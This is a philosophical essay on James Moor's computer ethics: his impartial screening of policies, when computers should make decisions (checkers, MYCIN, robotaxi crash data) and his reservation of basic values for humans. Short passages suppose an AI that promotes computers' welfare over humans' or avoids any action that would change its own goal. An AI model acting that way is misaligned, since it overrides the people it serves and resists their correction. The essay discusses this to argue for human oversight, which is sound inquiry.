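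Hooker's and Moor's theories differ over a rich programmer who never harms anyone but never helps a stranger. She acts wrongly under Hooker's code, which requires people to help those in greater need even if the sacrifices add up to a significant loss over a lifetime. Moor's theory gives no grounds for condemning her, because he left the question of positive rights open.

### Is the screen rule consequentialism?

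The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* defines a moral theory as consequentialist if it assesses acts, character traits, practices or institutions solely by the goodness of their consequences. Moor's theory seems to fit this definition, because his judges consider only consequences, both when they screen policies and when they rank them. A critic can conclude that Moor did not constrain consequentialism by justice, but only had people apply it to rules before they applied it to particular policies.

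Moor did not discuss this objection, but his text suggests a reply. A consequentialist adds up benefits and harms, so one person's terrible loss can be outweighed by many gains to others. Moor's judge asks whether she could *accept* the permission, and she could refuse it even if the total is positive. Rawls explained why she might. He doubted that people who regard themselves as equals would agree to a principle that may give some of them worse lives simply because others gain more. On this reply, the judge uses consequences as evidence, but a policy is just because each person could accept it.

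A consequentialist may answer that he can use the same standard. Brian Weatherson's post *Consequentialisms* (2003) described a theory on which one world is better than another if we would choose, from behind a veil of ignorance, to live in it. Right actions are those that lead to better worlds. Weatherson thought we would prefer a world where doctors do not kill a patient for her organs, even though we might be among the people her organs would have saved. He called the theory consequentialist, but Chris Bertram, commenting on the post, thought it might just put deontological constraints into a system that looks consequentialist. Asking which policies Moor's judges would accept therefore seems more useful than arguing over what to call their reasoning.

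### The one who loses

In an invented case, a company's software checks the identity of 1,000 people when they log in to their banks. It saves 999 of them some trouble, worth 2 units of good to each. It wrongly matches the remaining person with a known fraudster, and he loses his job and his home, which does him 1,000 units of harm. Without the software, nobody gains or loses anything. The total is 999 × 2 − 1,000 = +998 units, or an average of +0.998 per person.

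If each person had to accept the policy knowing how it would affect him, the ruined man would refuse. But a thief could reject prisons on the same grounds, so Moor needed judges who wear the blindfold and do not know who will lose. He did not say how these judges should deal with the risk that they will be the ones who lose.

Suppose one judge assumes that she is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 people and maximizes expected value. She has a 0.999 chance of gaining 2 units and a 0.001 chance of losing 1,000, so she expects 1.998 − 1 = +0.998 units and accepts the policy. Her expected gain always equals the average gain, so any judge who reasons this way chooses the policy with the highest average welfare. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism with an argument of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the writers often classed as rule consequentialists.

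A more cautious judge considers the worst that could happen to her. She might lose everything with the software but only a small convenience without it, so she rejects the policy. Both judges are impartial, and Moor gave no reason to call either irrational, so the policy is disputed. The strict screen, which requires every judge to accept a policy, removes it. If people use the lenient screen instead, the policy stays, and its positive total counts in its favor when they rank the remaining policies.

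The lenient screen gives the loser very little protection. If he lost 3,000 units instead of 1,000, the total would be −1,002 and both judges would reject the policy. But if ten times as many people used the software and 9,999 of them gained 2 units each, the total would be +16,998 and the first judge would accept the policy again, although the man would still lose 3,000 units.

Hooker's rule consequentialism might protect the man better. If the priority for the worst off made his loss count double, the original total would be 1,998 − 2,000 = −2, and the policy would fail. This is only an illustration, because Hooker does not specify in his definition how large the priority is, and he applied it to whole codes of rules. Lawlor (2004) says in *Hooker's ideal code and the sacrifice problem* that, on the face of it, Hooker has what he needs to avoid sacrificing innocent people. With a lenient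 screen, Moor's theory may therefore protect individuals less than the rule consequentialism it resembles.

Moor's judges also have to imagine that every company is allowed to do the same. Suppose 1,000 companies run such software on these 1,000 people, and each company's software ruins one of them at random. Someone with one false match still gains 2 units from each of the other 999 companies, so by this count he finishes 998 units ahead, though he may not feel that 999 quick logins make up for losing his house. About 26 percent of the people suffer two or more false matches and finish behind. The first judge still accepts the policy because the average person gains 998 units. The cautious judge still rejects it, so the two disagree even when they imagine that every company is allowed to run the software.

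The reply to the objection therefore works only with the strict screen, under which a cautious judge can veto a policy whatever its total. Her veto needs limits, or she could block surgery and air travel. Gert provides one by comparing the results of allowing a policy with the results of forbidding it. Patients die in surgery, but more would die without it, and the worst outcome for her is death whether surgery is allowed or forbidden. In the software case, a ban would leave each person only 2 units worse off.

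Moor's judges could also compare people's complaints one at a time. The ruined man loses 1,000 units under the policy, while nobody would lose more than 2 under a ban. T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory around comparisons like this, and they would give Moor a reason to reject the software regardless of how cautious a judge is. But they help less when one person's loss has to be weighed against equally large losses for each of several others.

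### One violation to prevent five

Suppose a blackmailer is about to publish the private medical records of five people. He will delete them if a technician publishes the records of the blackmailer's former employer, who has done nothing wrong. If exposing someone's records is such a serious violation, it seems strange to forbid the technician to do it once to prevent five such violations. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Nozick raised it himself when he asked why someone who cares so much about a constraint should not try to minimize violations of it.

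The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the paradox to the assumptions that an act is wrong because of its bad results and that the bad results of several such acts add up to something worse than those of one. Nozick rejected both. On his view, the blackmailer would wrong five people and the technician would wrong one, and her duty is not to wrong anyone herself. If others were allowed to use the employer whenever this reduced the number of violations, neither he nor anyone else would be inviolable.

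Moor cannot easily give this answer, because he did not draw Nozick's distinction between a constraint and a goal. He wrote that our first priority should be to avoid harming others unjustifiably "by protecting their rights". This could mean that the technician must respect the employer's rights, or that she should protect as many people's rights as she can.

The impartiality test does not clearly protect the employer either. A blindfolded judge is five times as likely to be one of the blackmailer's victims as to be the employer, so if she maximizes expected value, she will let the technician publish. A cautious judge has no obvious reason to object, because the worst outcome for her is having her records exposed, and that could happen whichever policy she chose. So even the strict screen, which protected the man ruined by the software, might not protect the employer.

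Moor's best answer is to consider what would happen if everyone knew about the permission. Blackmailers could then get anyone's records published by threatening to expose five other people. Technicians would sometimes believe empty threats, or expose someone only for the blackmailer to publish the other records anyway. The permission could easily lead to more exposures than it prevented, in which case both judges should reject it.

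This is a good reason to forbid the technician to publish, but it depends on facts about blackmailers and technicians. If the case were a freak accident that nobody could exploit, and the technician could not be mistaken, Moor would have little reason to object, but Nozick would still say that she must not use the employer.

### When the stakes are high

Few people think that the technician should keep the employer's records private if publishing them would save a city. Threshold deontologists hold that people may violate constraints only when the stakes pass a certain threshold. They can say that the technician may not expose one person to protect five, but may do so to prevent thousands of deaths.

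In a footnote, Nozick asked whether people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter about his view, argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The complaint has some force, because people may be entitled to refuse to be used for others' benefit in most cases but not in every case.

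But an example from Nozick makes thresholds look less attractive. Suppose a friend lends you a tool on condition that you do not use it in a certain way unless you would gain more than a specified amount. You cannot use it entirely as you like, but it is still a tool. Similarly, if a person's rights give way at a threshold, others may use that person once they have enough to gain. It is also hard to say where the threshold should be. If saving 1,000 lives is enough to justify killing someone and saving 999 is not, one additional life determines whether the killing is justified.

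Hooker's code includes a rule to prevent disaster, which allows someone to lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is. Driver questioned how well this rule fits with Hooker's limits on sacrifice. She imagined a woman, Molly, who could save hundreds of children from going blind by giving away her entire fortune. That looks like preventing a disaster, yet Hooker would seemingly let Molly keep her money.

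Moor wrote that "harming some people somewhat to avoid much greater harm" to them or others is sometimes completely justified, as when an airline strands its passengers to avoid a crash. The word "somewhat" limits this to fairly small harms, so it excludes killing people or causing them to lose their jobs and homes. The sentence therefore leaves open whether people may do something terrible to one person to prevent a catastrophe, which threshold deontology allows. They would have to put that question to the impartiality test, where the judges may disagree.

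It is also unclear how to measure "much greater harm". Suppose the identity software protected each of 999 people from a fraud that would do 2 units of harm, instead of just saving them some trouble. It would prevent 1,998 units of harm in total, about twice what the ruined man loses, but only 2 units for each person. Preventing enough small harms could justify causing a large one if Moor meant the total, but not if he meant the harm to each person.

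Rawls was stricter than Moor in one respect, because he thought an injustice is tolerable only when it is necessary to avoid an even greater injustice. Moor let people cause harm to avoid a greater harm, whether or not the greater harm would be an injustice. If engineers take over a stranger's computer to warn a town about a flood, they are not preventing an injustice, because nobody is responsible for the flood. Moor could deny that the takeover is itself an injustice. He wrote that he did not want policies to violate fundamental rights "unjustly", which implies that some violations are just.

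So Moor gave priority to an impartial judge's verdict rather than to rights over harms, since the judge has to weigh the harms before she can tell whether anyone may override a right. To answer the ruined man, the software company has to show that people who did not know whom the software would ruin could accept letting every company run it. It cannot answer him by showing that its policy does more good than harm.

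## When a computer should decide

At the identity-checking company, software rather than a person decides whether a particular customer looks like a fraudster. Moor asked in 1979 when people should let a computer make this sort of decision, twenty years before he asked what impartial people could accept. He wanted to avoid both "computerphilia and computerphobia" by looking for evidence of how well computers decide and what happens when they do.

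### Whether computers decide at all

Moor separated two senses of making a decision to answer the objection that computers never decide anything, and so there is no question of when they should. In the narrow sense, a person makes a decision just by selecting a course of action, as when a magician asks her to pick a card. In the broad sense, she also investigates and compares the options before selecting one. A critic may allow that people can use a computer to make decisions in the narrow sense, as they can use a coin, but deny that it can investigate or evaluate anything.

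Moor's counterexample was a checkers program that the computer scientist A. L. Samuel wrote. A computer cannot play checkers by working through every possible game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, and a machine that examined three billion a second would need 10^21 centuries. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach with a polynomial, a sum in which each term stands for some feature of the board:

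score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters.

Suppose a much simpler program considers only its lead in pieces, with a weight of 4, and its lead in central squares, with a weight of 1. Move A would put it one piece ahead but two central squares behind, and would score 4 − 2 = 2. Move B would leave the pieces level but put it three central squares ahead, and would score 3, so the program plays B. After many games, it might learn to give pieces a weight of 6. Move A would then score 6 − 2 = 4, and the program would play A instead. Samuel's program adjusted its weights through experience, sometimes by playing against itself, and tried out new features from a stockpile. It played poorly at first, but Moor reported that it eventually beat a champion.

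Moor called the way Samuel's checkers program picks its moves a paradigm of decision making in the broad sense. The program finds the available moves, evaluates them with a polynomial and chooses one. A person could use the same polynomial, though much more slowly, and nobody would deny that she was deciding. Samuel supplied the program's stockpile of features, but he did not choose its moves. A critic might still say that the real evaluation was his, but a player who learned from a book what to look for makes her own decisions.

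Another objection is that decisions have to be conscious. Moor pointed out that many human decisions are not, such as the complicated ones a driver makes in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. This does not fully answer the critic, who can say that a decision maker must at least be *capable* of consciousness, as the driver is. But Moor did not need to settle the point, because he was mainly concerned with control. If a program rejects a woman's loan application, she does not get the loan, whether or not the program is conscious.

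Moor thought that a computer can make decisions even when people are using it to do so. In his view, those who say that only the humans decide confuse the ability to make a decision with the power to make it, which comes from being in the right position and having the authority. Many Americans may be able to make a president's decisions, but only the elected president has the power to make them. Voters use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. Similarly, people can give a computer the power to decide, and they give up some control when they do. Moor thought that people who refuse to call this decision making are likely to underestimate how much computers could affect society.

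The distinction helps describe how judges now use AI. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* notes that most federal judges say in surveys that they use AI tools in some way. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The model may have been able to answer, but only the court had the power to decide the case. A judge who always adopted the model's answers would in practice hand over much of that power.

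### Three claims about competence

Before people give a computer the power to decide, they need to know how able it is. Logicians have proved that computers have some limits. For example, no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Moor set this limit aside because it seems to apply to people too, and computers would probably be better than people at trying. He wanted to know whether there are decisions that computers could never make as well as people. He thought nobody knew, and he made three claims:

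1. A computer's level of ability at a given intellectual activity is essentially an empirical matter.
2. People can gather evidence to find out what that level is.
3. For most intellectual activities, nobody yet knows whether computers will one day match or exceed people.

Moor thought this was common sense, but it put him at odds with both enthusiasts and skeptics. In 1958 the artificial intelligence researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted that "in the visible future" computers would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Moor saw no strong evidence for that. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress was extremely unlikely, because people grasp a whole situation at once in a way that nobody can program. Moor agreed that people do this. We immediately understand several meanings of "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which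 no computer has ever had", without noticing ourselves analyze the sentence. But he argued that we may be following rules without being aware of it, and that a computer could perhaps follow the same ones.

Moor's example of uneven ability was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data. It was an expert on certain families of molecules, even compared with the best chemists, but in most of chemistry it did no better than a novice. A computer's success at one task is therefore poor evidence that it can do a related one, so people have to test it on each.

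### Clear and fuzzy standards

How people should test a computer depends on the kind of decision it makes. Moor described two extremes, with many decisions between them. At one extreme, decisions have *clear standards*, so people can classify each one as correct or incorrect. Betting on horse races is an example. If a bettor regularly picks winners, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how, and his explanations are "small consolation" if he picks losers.

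Under *fuzzy standards*, at least some decisions are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. A woman who becomes a lawyer may never know whether she should have become a doctor. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, but a colleague can read his reasons for each one. The fuzzier the standards, the harder it is to establish a record of correct decisions, and the more evaluators have to rely on the decision maker's justifications.

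Even when the standards for a decision are clear, a computer may not have enough of a record to show that it is competent. Samuel's checkers program won or lost each game, but Moor thought it would have to play many games against a variety of opponents to establish its competence. If people have no record, or do not trust it, they need justifications for the computer's decisions. They can also examine how the program works. Moor did not think this was essential, because we usually judge other people competent without knowing what goes on inside them, but he thought it was useful in practice because a program that generally performs well may have hidden bugs. He did not think a computer had to reach its decisions as people do, since one that decides better than they do very likely works differently.

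A program's justification can also mislead people. It may be convincing even when the decision is wrong, or have little to do with how the program reached the decision. Moor's main example of a computer that decides under fuzzy standards largely avoided the second problem.

### MYCIN and the specialists

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which drugs to give hospital patients with bacterial infections. Doctors often have to prescribe before a laboratory has identified the bacteria, and even experts disagree about the best treatment. MYCIN prompted the doctor for test results and details such as the patient's allergies and kidney function, then recommended a therapy. It had over 200 rules for what to conclude or do under given conditions. A doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it generated an answer from the rules it was using.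 Moor reported that in a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases.

This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts accept each other's recommendations. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), published the same year as Moor's article, provided that comparison. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases. The researchers gave written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a senior fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. To the resulting prescriptions they added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

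| Prescriber | Favorable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators approved, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, on average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

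MYCIN got the most favorable ratings, but this does not show that it was better than the specialists. It got only two more than the highest-rated specialist, who got 50, and there were only ten cases. The researchers found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, perhaps largely because of the student's low ratings. They concluded only that MYCIN "compares favorably" with the specialists, which their results support.

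The ratings also show how fuzzy the standards were, since the evaluators rejected about a third of even MYCIN's prescriptions. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Doctors have since made a similar comparison with a language model. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026 and summarized by the medical reference service Epocrates, physicians rated diagnoses for 76 emergency patients without knowing who or what had made them. At triage, when the staff know least about a patient, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 percent for the physicians it was compared with. OpenAI released the model in 2024, so newer ones may do better. The study is evidence that a computer can match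 doctors at this task. But the model worked only from text, as MYCIN had, and a doctor also has to examine the patient and decide what to write down. The researchers called for clinical trials to find out whether such a model is safe and useful in practice.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought people should never let computers act as judges or psychiatrists, however well they performed. He accepted that computers could make such decisions and might get some right. But he claimed they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared computers to outsiders who make decisions about members of a culture they do not share.

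Moor replied that Weizenbaum was confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. An outsider who knows too little about people may well make bad decisions for them, but he can learn. A visiting physician, for example, may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community. A computer never gets a bacterial infection, but it may be very good at deciding how to treat one. People may still have good reasons not to give an outsider the power to decide.

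Moor also complained that Weizenbaum had not explained what he meant by "bases", which could be the computer's internal operation or the justifications it could give. Either way, Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject them. A computer judge might cite detailed precedents, or even offer a superb philosophical theory of justice. Moor admitted that this might never happen, but Weizenbaum had claimed that it was impossible.

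This is a good answer to someone who thinks that computers are bound to judge badly, but a weaker one to Weizenbaum, who objected even to their correct decisions. A convicted man may feel entitled to a judge who knows what it would be like to lose ten years of her own life. A computer could not be such a judge, even if it had read everything that prisoners have written about the experience. Moor could count the man's feeling as one consideration against using the computer, but then sufficiently better sentencing could outweigh it, which Weizenbaum would not have accepted.

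Researchers have begun to gather the kind of evidence about judging that Moor wanted. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o that others had run on 31 US federal judges, using a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the human judges responded more to sympathy.

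In a passage that the US bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes, Posner and Saran counted it as a strength that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have a bad result. Someone who thinks judges should simply apply the law will see this as a weakness and conclude that GPT-4o did better. Posner and Saran also noted that GPT-4o decided nearly the same way as law students, and students are presumably not better judges than professionals.

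A longer record of GPT-4o's decisions would not resolve this disagreement, because people would still have to agree on whether responding to sympathy is a mistake. In medical diagnosis, by contrast, they can often find out later what was wrong with the patient. Moor was right that competence at judging is *partly* an empirical matter, but people have to define good judging before they can measure it.

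### Three maxims Moor rejected

People may have reasons not to let a computer decide, even if it is competent. Moor considered three simple rules for limiting computers and called them dubious maxims. He thought each seemed plausible but failed in some cases.

One maxim was that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy deciding things for themselves, and a computer that told a man which shoe to put on first would make his life worse even if it chose competently. But Moor thought there was a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make certain medical decisions that people want to make, if its diagnoses and suggested treatments were so much better that they would save many lives and prevent much suffering.

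This example works better against doctors than against patients. A doctor's enjoyment of diagnosis is a poor reason to let more people die. But a patient who wants to decide whether to have an operation usually has more at stake than the pleasure of deciding, because it is her body. A computer that only suggests treatments leaves that decision to her. Kuflik (1999) argued in *Computers in control* that there is a limit to how much of our lives anyone or anything else can appropriately live for us. For example, a computer might find a gift your friend would like more, but part of the point of a gift is that you chose it.

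Moor gave counterexamples to another maxim, that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. The maxim seems sensible when lives depend on the decision. But some kinds of factory work and prolonged space travel, he argued, may be so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it is better to accept somewhat worse decisions from computers than to make people do the work.

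Whether it is right to spare workers by using a less competent computer may depend on who suffers from the worse decisions. Suppose that human inspectors in a dusty factory miss 2 defective brake parts in 10,000, and a computer misses 4. Switching to the computer helps the inspectors a great deal but doubles the risk that drivers face from missed defects. If the factory made light bulbs instead, using the computer would be an easy choice. An employer might also use a less competent computer because it is cheap and then claim to be sparing the workers. Moor expected economic incentives to strongly discourage people from asking whether a computer should be deciding.

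Moor thought the last maxim, that computers should never make decisions humans cannot override, would seem the most reasonable, especially to people who had read science fiction about computers enslaving humans. As a counterexample, he imagined that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people and injure hundreds of thousands, that there are far fewer deaths and injuries when computers drive, and that the accident rate soars whenever people override the computers. He argued that there would then be a persuasive moral and prudential case for not letting people override them.

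### What the crash records show

By 2026 there is good evidence that computers can drive with fewer crashes than people, at least in some American cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, so its rate is 82 percent lower. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes an independent study with a similar result. The institute's researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human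 drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, although in Austin, where the sample was small, their overall crash rate was 4 percent higher. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths alone, so the evidence does not yet establish the reduction in deaths that Moor supposed.

Both studies compare Waymo with the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, sleepy or looking at their phones, so a careful driver can object that the average doesn't describe her. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that many of the human drivers had old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. On its page, Waymo partly answers the criticism about old cars with a study of insurance claims, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury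 claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Her objection matters if a small group of drivers causes most of the crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates in the IIHS study as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Suppose dangerous drivers do a fifth of the driving and cause half of the crashes. The other drivers would then have about 4.06 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 crashes per million miles, still twice Waymo's rate. But if the dangerous drivers caused four-fifths of the crashes, the others would have only about 4.06 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.0, and an average careful driver would be slightly safer than Waymo. She cannot tell from the 68 percent figure which of these is closer to the truth.

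Neither study tests whether accidents soar when people override the computer, because both report on cars with no human driver, although a Waymo car can ask a human agent for information in unusual situations. IIHS gives some reason to doubt that a human backup would add much safety. People who supervise partly automated cars get bored and stop paying attention, and many trust the technology too much. But Moor needed evidence that people make things worse by overriding the computer, and these findings show only that they may fail to take over when they should.

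Even if all of Moor's suppositions are true, his example only gives a reason to stop passengers from seizing control during a trip. Regulators could still order a company to take its cars off the road if the software became dangerous. Kuflik thought people could reasonably defer to a computer that knows more than they do, as long as they checked periodically that it was working as they had authorized and could withdraw its authority if it was not. Someone can therefore accept Moor's example and keep a weaker version of the maxim, that people must always be able to overrule a computer at *some* level.

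Regulators need good information to do this. According to IIHS, American companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Of the companies in its study, only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others, so a regulator with full authority to stop their cars would not know whether she should.

### The instrumental view

Moor concluded that people should let a computer decide when this serves their goals and values better than leaving the decision to a person. His one exception was the choice of the basic goals and values themselves, which he reserved for people. People therefore have to find out how competent the computer is and what happens when they let it decide. The maxims are still useful as reminders to consider that people enjoy deciding, are better at some tasks and can correct mistakes.

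Moor wanted people to compare computers with human decision makers "for particular situations", but his driving example requires defining a situation broadly. A passenger might see that her car is about to drive into floodwater that its sensors have missed. On that trip, people would be better off if she could take the wheel. Moor's argument for stopping her is that if passengers in general can take over, more will cause accidents than prevent them. In effect, he was already comparing rules for everyone in 1979, although he did not yet describe his method that way.

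Moor wanted people to keep asking two questions about any computer that makes decisions. What is it competent to do, and how has this been demonstrated? Given our goals and values, why is it better for the computer to decide than for a person? He worried that people would accept "the computer says so" as an answer. In his example, a company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, when it has only worked out which 20 percent of the employees have the least seniority. Somebody at the company chose the size of the layoff, and that person could be a bad judge of how many workers the company needs, even though the computer may have compiled the list perfectly.

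## The decisions Moor reserved for humans

Moor thought only humans should decide what our goals and values are. They have to be decided before anyone can ask whether a computer would serve them better than a person would. His examples of basic goals were promoting human life and happiness, decreasing suffering, and searching for truth and understanding.

His argument takes up one paragraph of the 1979 article and has three premises:

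1. Our basic goals and values are the ultimate standards by which we judge actions and decisions.
2. By definition, there are no further goals or values by which to judge these.
3. We want computers to work for our ends.

He concluded that we should not let computers decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them matter more.

People cannot apply Moor's usual test to the choice of goals. They can judge whether a computer picks better treatments than a doctor because they already want patients to live. If the computer chose the goals, people would have no goal by which to judge its choice.

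Suppose a town counts a unit of safety as worth 3 and a unit of freedom as worth 1. A night curfew would add 4 units of safety and take away 5 units of freedom, so it scores 4 × 3 − 5 = 7, and the town imposes it. A computer then changes the town's priorities so that each unit counts as 1. The curfew now scores 4 − 5 = −1, and the town lifts it. Lifting it is a loss of 7 under the old priorities and a gain of 1 under the new ones. Neither figure shows which priorities are better, because each was calculated using one of the two sets being compared.

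Moor allowed that a computer might one day produce a superb theory of justice. Even then, he would not have let it choose our basic goals, because it might choose goals that are not ours. He gave the example of a computer that decides to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare. Such a computer could be extremely competent, which would make things worse for us.

### Whose ends?

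If people judge new goals by the ones they have now, the new goals will rarely look like an improvement. *Fully Autonomous AI* describes similar reasoning about machines. A machine whose only goal was to maximize one quantity would never take an action if it could foresee that the action would change that goal.

People are less single-minded, because they have several basic values and can use some to criticize others. A society that prizes obedience may come to care about it less after noticing how much suffering it causes. So we can judge one value by the rest, even though we have nothing further by which to judge them all at once. A computer might help by pointing out the suffering. Moor's distinction between the ability and the power to decide permits this, because people who change their minds after hearing a computer's argument have still made the decision themselves.

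The objection that a whole society's goals can be wrong is harder to answer. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* says that machines capable of moral judgment would hold themselves to a standard independent of both their own motivations and ours. If there is such a standard, Moor's second premise is false. For example, slaveholders could follow his ban faithfully while their computers kept helping them run their plantations.

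Moor might reply that a computer should try to persuade the slaveholders, not overrule them. But the slaves never agreed to the slaveholders' goals. Moor wrote that we want computers to work for "our ends", but he did not say who "we" are, and his argument requires an answer to that question whenever people disagree about basic values.

### How much the ban excludes

Moor thought the ban did not limit computers very much, because our basic goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. He was probably right about the goals, but people set priorities among them all the time, often without noticing.

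Discover's *The Ethics Equation* (2022) describes how doctors had to decide which patients should get scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. For example, two patients might both need the only available ventilator to survive. One, a 35-year-old woman, has a 50 percent chance of surviving on it and would then live about 40 more years. The other, a 65-year-old man, has an 80 percent chance and would then live about 15 more. The hospital should treat the man if it wants to save as many lives as it can, but the woman if it wants to save as many years of life as it can, because 0.5 × 40 = 20 expected years is more than 0.8 × 15 = 12.

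If the hospital has chosen the rule, a computer that applies it only does the arithmetic. Letting the computer choose between the rules would mean letting it decide how much a patient's chance of survival should count against the length of a life, which is not a medical question.

Samuel's checkers program also had to weigh one thing against another, and nobody minded that it learned the weights. If it won more games after changing the weight on central squares, the change was a good one. A triage program could learn its weights in a similar way, from thousands of doctors' past decisions, but it has no equivalent of winning to test them against. Even if its weights reproduced the doctors' decisions, including those made out of prejudice or exhaustion, this would not show that the weights were right.

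Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives a less dramatic example. A bank that uses software to judge borrowers may care less about accuracy than about avoiding bad loans, even if it turns away people who would have repaid. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay. With a generous cutoff, the bank lends to 880 of them and to 60 of the other 100, so it is wrong about 80 people. With a strict cutoff, it lends to 700 of the reliable applicants and 10 of the others, so it is wrong about 210. The strict cutoff prevents 50 bad loans but denies loans to 180 more people who would have repaid. The bank cannot learn from better data how many reliable applicants it should turn away to avoid one bad loan.

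If Moor's ban covers only decisions to replace an ultimate norm, it rarely applies and so hardly limits computers. If it covers every decision about how to trade one basic value for another, it affects hospitals, banks and courts every day. The narrow reading is hard to accept because Moor mentioned priorities each time he stated the ban.

A sensible compromise is for people to set the trade-offs and for computers to apply them. Computers would still have plenty to do, but Moor underestimated how much work his ban would require of people, who would have to notice each trade-off, choose a weight and be ready to defend it.

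### Johnson's objection

The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025) disputes Moor's conclusion that computers should never choose human values and goals. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, she suggests that nobody could follow this rule, because the decisions computers make inherently involve values.

In an earlier paper, *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue that social values are abstract, so people have to interpret them, and the interpretations change. Until the 1970s, for example, nobody connected respect for persons with medicine. Then people took it to mean that doctors must get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Some companies think they respect privacy if customers agree to a long policy that few of them read, but activists call this a sham.

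If this is right, the town in the curfew example could not finish choosing its values before handing them to a computer. "Safety counts for 3" does not determine whether a teenager loitering outside a shop makes anyone less safe. Whoever applies the value has to decide that, and the decision partly settles what the value means.

Johnson and Verdicchio discuss a case in which nobody seems to have chosen the outcome. The researchers Lambrecht and Tucker placed an advertisement for science and technology jobs on a social network. The wording was gender-neutral, but the network showed the advertisement to fewer women than men. The network auctioned each advertising slot, and younger women were expensive to reach because companies selling products bid heavily for their attention. A program designed to keep costs down therefore showed the advertisement to more men. Women had less opportunity to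 hear about the jobs, although no advertiser had asked for that and no line of the program specified a preference for men.

Moor wanted to keep computers from deciding our priorities. In this case, it is hard to say that the computer or any particular person decided anything about men and women.

Moor's best reply starts from Johnson and Verdicchio's own claim that values remain in human beings and not in the technology. If so, the advertising program had an effect that people can call unfair by a value they already hold, but it did not choose a value itself. Moor could then treat his ban as a rule about authority. Computers will influence what people care about, as newspapers do, but people must not let a computer's output settle what they *ought* to care about. Once somebody has discovered that women see fewer of the advertisements, the network cannot defend the result by pointing to the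 auction, and a person has to decide whether to keep it.

This saves the ban, but makes it much harder to follow. People would have to keep reviewing what their computers do instead of settling the values in advance, and they can review only what they notice. Lambrecht and Tucker found the pattern by running an experiment. The reviewers' own values may also change. Doctors who have spent a decade following a formula based on years of life may come to find it obvious, without anyone, human or computer, having decided that they should. Moor's ban applies to decisions, so it does not prevent this kind of change.

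### Who answers for the decision

Moor shared the common worry that computers would make life less human. He thought the danger was that people might stop taking responsibility, not that computers are incompetent or evil. The computers he had in mind were not persons. They cause things to happen but are not morally or legally responsible for them. "One cannot sue a computer", he wrote. People are therefore responsible for choosing to let a computer decide, and they remain responsible for as long as it does.

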